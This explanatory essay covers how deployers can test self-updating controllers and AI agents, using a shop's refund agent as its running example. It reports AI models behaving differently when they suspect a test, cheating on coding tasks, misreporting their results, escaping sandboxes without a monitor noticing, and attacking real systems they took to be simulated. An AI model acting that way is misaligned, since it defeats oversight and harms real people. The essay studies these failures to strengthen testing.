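Since the learned behaviour will change, the owner has to approve the parts that stay the same. These are the fixed limits, the procedure for accepting updates, and the fallback that takes over when something goes wrong.

Limits on a learning controller's actions are easier to verify than limits on the results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments with the equipment company Trane in two commercial buildings. The learning software recommended settings for the ordinary controllers, and returned control to the existing sequence of operation if it had no safe action left. Its designers could guarantee limits on its actions, but could only predict whether future sensor readings would stay within bounds. A tester can check a limit on valve speed by requesting a faster movement, but a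 promise that the room will stay below 26°C depends on an accurate forecast, so someone has to keep checking that the promise holds.

The limits also matter more when the software has more direct control. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learning software that adjusts a conventional controller or sets its targets from software that replaces the controller. If the software only sets targets, the conventional controller still operates the valve.

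To test an update procedure, the tester can submit a deliberately bad candidate and check that the evaluator rejects it, then practise restoring an earlier version. The evaluator should always compare candidates with a fixed, approved version. If each night's controller only had to keep a valve setting within 2 percentage points of the previous night's, the setting could move from 30% to 90% in a month.

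Frequent updates also give a bad version more chances to pass. Suppose an agent's deployer requires 300 clean test runs before every nightly update, which a candidate with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing. If the learner produced a candidate like that every night for 30 nights, the chance of at least one getting through would be

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

The deployer would need about 635 clean runs a night to bring the monthly figure down to 5%. It would also need fresh cases, because the learner might otherwise get better at the test cases without improving on real ones.

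The fallback needs retesting too, because it may deteriorate while nobody uses it. The hotel can return to its ordinary control loop only if that loop still works. A shop that falls back on its staff needs enough people who still know how to handle refunds.

Medical regulation already has a way to approve changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends a plan with three parts: the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), a law firm's summary of an earlier version, suggests that such plans may be particularly useful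 for devices designed to evolve. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) points out that other changes can still require a new submission.

A shop could write a similar plan for its refund agent:

- **Planned changes:** The agent may remember facts about a customer's orders for 90 days. It may not create rules about who deserves a refund.
- **Method:** Each night, the shop saves a copy of the memory and runs a fixed set of cases. If the agent fails, the shop restores the last approved copy.
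- **Impact:** A bad memory could cause wrong refunds for up to a day, within the daily spending cap.

Anything else, such as training the model on past conversations, would need a full set of tests before release. The comparison with the FDA has limits, because the agency's approach depends on the manufacturer's ability to describe the changes beforehand. A plan that let an agent learn whatever improved its score would describe the learning method without specifying the resulting behaviour.

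### Agents that remember

An agent's memory can change its behaviour even if its model stays the same. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary memories make an agent less safe when nobody is attacking it. They created about 4,000 office tasks for a fictional medical practice and another 4,000 for a university registrar. After every 200 tasks, they gave the agent the same 40 requests, without letting it store them. They also ran each request with no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent failed with its memory, behaved safely without it, and had taken the unsafe content from a stored record.

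Violations generally became more common as the memory grew. The rate reached about 30–50% with systems that searched widely through old records, but mostly stayed at 10–20% with a system that used only recent records. These rates are much higher than a deployer should expect in everyday use, because the researchers chose requests on which at least one system had already failed. A random set of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

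The stored facts could cause harm even when they were correct. In one case, the memory system combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a note that gave the range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure no email had authorised.

The decline may also be sudden. In an experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent's safety stayed stable as it accumulated experience, then collapsed at round 60. A tester who stopped at round 50 would have seen no warning. The paper also found that agents could reuse shortcuts that had coincided with past success. For example, a refund agent may learn to approve doubtful claims if its memory marks conversations with happy customers as successes.

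*MemEvoBench* (2026) found that fixed defensive instructions did not adequately protect agents exposed to misleading memories and biased feedback. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends separate controls over what an agent may write to memory, how long it keeps the information, when it may retrieve it, and how someone can delete it. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) notes that few agents let old memories expire or check memories when they retrieve them. However, expiry can remove useful records, such as last year's claims, which a shop may need to recognise a repeat fraudster.

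The hotel's forecasting program learns every five minutes, but its designers limited how much one corrupt reading can change it. A shop could similarly prevent one customer's conversation from affecting how its agent treats anyone else. If a lesson from one conversation seems useful for every customer, staff could write it into the agent's instructions and test it, much as the engineers in the office building turned a controller's behaviour into schedules.

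A monitor can also check memories before the agent uses them. The one built by Al-Tawaha and colleagues detected 97–98% of the cases that led to violations, but judging by its reported scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. That could still be acceptable if responding to a warning takes little effort. The shop could have the agent answer again without its memory, or pass the case to staff.

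Rolling back an agent's memory is harder than rolling back a valve controller. Restoring yesterday's copy also removes true information, such as the record of a promise the agent made to a customer this morning. Deleting a single bad record may not help if the system has already merged it into a summary. The shop therefore needs to know which records each summary came from.

### Retraining, customers and other agents

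Retraining an agent's model on its past work can change any part of its behaviour, including skills unrelated to the new data. Given Prakash and colleagues' results, a deployer shouldn't assume that two models trained the same way will behave alike, so it has to test the exact version it will install.

The training records can be misleading too. As with the thermostat, the deployer should confirm in the payment ledger that a refund went through before the agent learns from it. Wrongly refused customers often leave without complaining, so the agent would learn from the approvals people liked but rarely from its wrong refusals.

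An agent's results can also worsen when the agent hasn't changed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran agents with and without memory on 1,867 emails from one Enron mailbox in the period before the energy company's collapse. Violations accumulated for both agents as the emails became more frequent and more sensitive. Someone who had tested only the agent with memory might have blamed the memory for the whole increase.

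A deployer can separate these causes by tracking results on fixed cases alongside a sample of recent requests.

| Fixed cases | Recent requests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The agent has changed, and perhaps the requests have too |
| Same | Worse | The requests or the connected systems have changed |
| Worse | Same | The agent has changed in a way that recent requests haven't exposed |

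Running the fixed cases again with an empty memory would show whether the memory or something else in the agent is responsible.

Customers' own software agents could speed up these changes. An agent might send a shop a hundred versions of the same complaint, see which got a refund, and use that wording from then on. If the shop's refund agent stored those conversations, it might start treating the successful wording as a sign of a genuine claim.

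### Permitted actions that do harm together

Each limit in the hotel applies to one number, the position of a valve. All 104 valves could stay within their individual limits and together draw more chilled water than the plant can supply. Engineers can prevent this by measuring the total flow in the main pipe and capping it, but an agent's actions often can't be totaled this way because they have no common unit.

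Money is the easier case. Suppose the refund agent is allowed to refund a card, issue store credit or send a replacement. A customer who persuades it to do all three for one damaged coat receives far more than the coat was worth, although each action was permitted. The shop can prevent this by capping the combined value of all three at the price of the order.

Information is harder to control. The agent is allowed to look up delivery addresses and answer questions about orders. If a customer's violent former partner writes in and knows the order number, those two actions could reveal where the customer lives.

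Al-Tawaha and colleagues found a similar problem with agents that work on a user's computer. In their example, an agent writes a routine health-check script and saves a note on how to run it. When the user later asks for the check, the agent follows its own note and exposes passwords or other credentials. The researchers tested 20 tasks of this kind with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless memory (a token is a short piece of text). In all seven combinations of model and platform, exposures became more common as the memory grew, and no agent flagged the danger. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase, so better models may reduce the problem. GPT-5.4 exposed credentials in 10% of cases on one platform and 30% on the other, so the platform mattered too.

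Testing every combination is impractical. An agent with 12 permitted actions can perform 248,832 sequences of five actions, before counting different customers, amounts and memories. Most of those sequences are harmless, but the tester doesn't know in advance which ones are harmful.

A deployer can instead remove one part of a dangerous combination. Without access to the address, the refund agent could still confirm that a parcel has been sent. It could not help a customer check the address for a typing error, so the shop would need to send those requests to staff or a page that requires a login.

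If the agent needs both permissions, the tester can plant information that should never leave the system. Al-Tawaha and colleagues put unique fake credentials in the agents' files, then searched the agents' replies, saved files and tool logs for those credentials. A shop could do the same with the address of an invented customer. The search would catch an exact copy but miss a paraphrase, such as a reply telling the former partner that the customer had moved to the street behind the station.

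## Systems that can tell they are being tested

When a tester enters a false outdoor temperature of 60°F into a building controller, the controller responds as it would to a true reading. It cannot detect that the afternoon is hot or that a tester is present. Functional tests of buildings assume that a system responds the same way during a test as in normal operation, and for a fixed control program this assumption is nearly always safe.

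A language model takes in much more than one number. Suppose the tester writes to the refund agent as "Jane Doe", about a $101 order placed a minute earlier, with a story that touches three of the shop's rules at once. The model has read about AI evaluations in its training and may conclude that this is one. Inconsistent tool responses or data can also reveal a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). If the agent then takes more care than it would with a real customer, the test result describes only how it behaves when it suspects a test. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness or test awareness, whether or not the model is right.

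### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Before language models existed, engineers had already dealt with a machine that detected when it was being tested. American regulators checked a car's exhaust emissions by running the car on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a fixed speed schedule. Volkswagen's diesel software detected the schedule from the steering wheel position, speed, length of the run and air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and switched to a much weaker setting on the road.

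In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars that they had driven on ordinary roads with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars had met the limit in laboratory tests on rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road too, so hills and traffic could not explain the Volkswagens' results.

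Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars. As part of their tests on the repaired cars, California's regulators repeatedly drove one portion of the laboratory schedule. This kept the precision of testing on rollers but departed from the standard test, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose throughout the run. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

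Much of this method transfers to agents. The researchers measured the same quantity in the test and in ordinary use, used an instrument that the car's software could not influence, and compared the car with another make. Testers of agents can also do as California did and vary a familiar test to see whether the good result holds.

Nitrogen oxide emissions can be measured in grams on any road, but somebody has to judge whether an agent handled a refund correctly. Investigators could also search Volkswagen's software for the code that changed the car's behavior during tests, because engineers had written it deliberately. A language model can recognize tests without anyone programming it to, so there is no equivalent line of code to find.

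### Mentioning a test, recognising one and acting on it

Reports on test awareness often run together three findings that call for different evidence.

The easiest evidence to collect is a mention of a test in a model's written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This doesn't show that the model was sure, or that it acted on the thought. The figure would also mean less if it had the same suspicion during most of its real work, because the suspicion then wouldn't show that the model could tell tests from real use.

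Such counts also depend on wording. Mentions of testing rose by about 30% between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic attributes this mainly to the newer model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently. The counts also miss suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Researchers who examined Mythos Preview's internal activity found such suspicions in about 29% of transcripts, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

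Models from more than one company and country can tell when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months. A deployer who switches to another developer's model is therefore unlikely to escape the problem for long.

A second finding is that a model can distinguish tests from real use, whether or not it says so. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". A model that can tell the difference may still behave the same way in both settings, and Anthropic reports "only modest behavioral effects" in the same system card.

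Evidence that a model acts differently because of a test is the scarcest kind, and it matters most to a deployer. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the closest evidence in Anthropic's own figures. A judge used readings of the model's internal activity to score transcripts of behavioural tests from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The choice could have been to behave better, to behave worse because nothing seemed real, or to ask whether the situation was a test.

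*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured the direction and size of the change in a model's behaviour when it is told it is being tested. The experiment used one programming task that offered an easy way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% when peralice began the prompt with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%.

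The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line tells the model it is being tested, but it also suggests that conduct matters, which a model could take as an instruction not to cheat. Announcing a benchmark "that measures speed" instead would help separate these two effects. The 34% may not represent real use either, because the model may have suspected a test without being told.

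On a wider set of tasks built to elicit cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with unintended flaws. This is again only one task, but it fits what one would expect from a model that recognises when a task was built to elicit cheating.

Anthropic's recent safety results are therefore hard to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. Better training or better recognition of sandboxes could explain the drop. Anthropic acknowledged in November 2026 that the model's real-world behaviour is harder to predict because it more often suspects it is being tested.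 According to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026), Anthropic and AISI have disagreed over which explanation accounts for why models newer than Mythos 5 behave better.

The possible damage to a test record can be calculated. Take the worst case, in which an agent never fails when it suspects a test, suspects one in a fraction s of its n test runs, and never suspects one in live work. Only the unsuspected runs give any information about live failures, so after n clean runs

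upper bound on the live failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ (n × (1 − s))

With 300 clean runs and no suspicion, the bound is 1%. If the agent suspects a test in 96% of those runs (s = 96%), the bound is 25%. Real agents will usually be far from this worst case, because a model that suspects a test can still fail it. But making the tests harder to recognise improves the bound much faster than adding more runs of the same recognisable kind.

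### Taking reality for a test

A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

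AISI had a related incident with Mythos 5, this time after deliberately allowing internet access. In 9 of 43 test runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then rebuilt the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that its targets were simulated may therefore have been partly an excuse.

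In Anthropic's reproduction of the earlier incidents, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for the real world, because the setting really was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues instead recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence of a failure even when the model believes it is in a simulation. This is the safer position for a deployer. Although good conduct in a recognised test is weak evidence, bad conduct still counts because the agent may one day mistake a real customer's request, such as the widow's about her late husband's coat, for one a tester made up.

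A shop can check for this directly by running 200 cases in the sandbox twice, once with obvious clues that they are tests and once without, and comparing the payments. An agent that pays more freely when it sees the clues is careless whenever it thinks the money isn't real. If it pays more strictly, the test results have overstated how careful it is. If the two sets match, the shop has some evidence of what Cheema calls evaluation invariance, although the agent may have recognised the cases without clues as tests too.

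### Tests that are harder to recognise

**Replaying real cases** avoids invented stories. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, by hugobowne, describes how Anthropic starts some of its automated behavioural tests from real user sessions and copies of the company's own code. For the shop, replay would show whether the agent treats genuine complaints as well as it treats the tester's. Like shadow operation, it can't show how the customer would have replied to the agent.

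The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because customers' letters end up in a test system and perhaps with the model's developer. Removing names helps, but a letter from "Customer 14" about an order that no longer exists lets the agent recognize the test again. The shop has to replace each name and order consistently and set the agent's clock to match.

Public test cases are also weaker because the model may already know the answers. When the security company Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 programming tasks, it confirmed that the model cheated on 38, almost always by recalling the published fix. Test cases drawn from a shop's own unpublished records mostly avoid this problem.

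**Unannounced checks** are occasional requests that the shop sends through its marked test accounts on random days, mixed in with real requests, much as a retailer uses mystery shoppers. They can reveal the kind of difference between test and everyday behavior that Volkswagen's software hid, because the agent is using its live tools and permissions. They expose little private information because the customer is invented. But they take up staff time when the agent passes a case on, and a check that interferes with a shared system, for example by delaying payment confirmations, could harm real customers. The shop should introduce faults of that kind only in a copy of the system or on a connection that only the test account uses.

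The checks will miss rare failures. If all fifty checks in a month pass, the failure rate for that kind of request could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The checks also lose their value if the tester always uses the same card or delivery address, because the agent may recognize the test, especially if it has a memory.

Realistic tests are riskier when the agents are more capable. UK AISI had given its agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. After the incident, it paused its most dangerous cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. A refund agent on a test account can do far less damage, provided that the payment software enforces its limits.

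**Comparing test and service records** comes closest to what the West Virginia researchers did. Staff judge a random sample of live decisions by the same standard as the test decisions, without knowing which are which, and compare failure rates within each type of request. The shop would need about 770 test cases and 770 live cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% in tests to 3% in live use. Somebody has to read real customers' conversations, and a difference in failure rates may reflect harder live cases rather than test awareness. Repeating some of the live cases in the sandbox would help to distinguish these two explanations.

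Large searches of records can find serious incidents that tests missed, but only in the records they cover. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. The fourth was in a set that the scan had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, and found no other incidents as serious.

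The records must also contain enough information to judge the agent's behaviour. AISI tried a monitor that saw a model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest of its simulated sandboxes, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). The model refused the task in 64% of runs, so these escapes amounted to about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Reading the reasoning as well would help, but OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less of it when told that a monitor is watching.

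**Outcome measures that the agent cannot influence** work whether or not it suspects a test. For the shop, these include the payment ledger, the bank's record of disputed charges and the warehouse's count of returned coats. The shop already holds these records, so using them requires little extra personal data. Their main drawback is delay, because a customer has usually been harmed before the harm appears in the figures. They also miss customers who accept a wrong refusal and leave.

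The agent's own account is not such a measure. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 reported slightly different numbers for its solutions from the ones in its code. Its claims were convincing enough that peralice first suspected a fault in the grading software. Satisfaction scores are doubtful too, and an agent can raise them by asking for a good rating.

A small shop would probably get the most from the ledger and a few unannounced orders each week, which cost little and don't expose any customer's letters. Comparing hundreds of judged cases makes more sense for a company whose agent handles thousands of refunds a day.

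### Failures that have nothing to do with tests

Many failures of deployed agents are ordinary errors, such as the faults in Claude Code in spring 2026, the scans that never reached the clot detector and the double payments after delayed requests. A sceptic could fairly argue that test awareness is a distraction from such errors. Suspecting a test would not have improved the system's performance in any of these cases. A model that misreads a photograph of a torn coat will also misread it during a test.

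This argument is right about a large share of the tests a deployer needs. Awareness of a test can improve a result only where the agent could have done better and didn't, through carelessness, a tempting shortcut or indifference to a rule. For the refund agent, awareness hardly affects tests of permissions, stop orders or payment limits, because other software decides the outcome. It could affect whether the agent really looks for signs of fraud, gives in to a persistent customer or admits a mistake. It could also prevent some errors that look like a lack of ability, since an agent that suspects a test may check the order twice.

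The sceptic's case also weakens as testing improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new agent has 100 faults, of which 90 are ordinary and 10 appear only when the agent sees no sign of a test. If testing finds and removes 80% of the ordinary faults, 18 of them remain along with all 10 of the others, which now make up 36% of the total instead of 10%. Nobody has published a count of live failures that separates the two kinds. A deployer that has never tested its agent with a delayed payment confirmation should do that first, but one that has completed the whole test procedure has more reason to spend its next week on unannounced orders.
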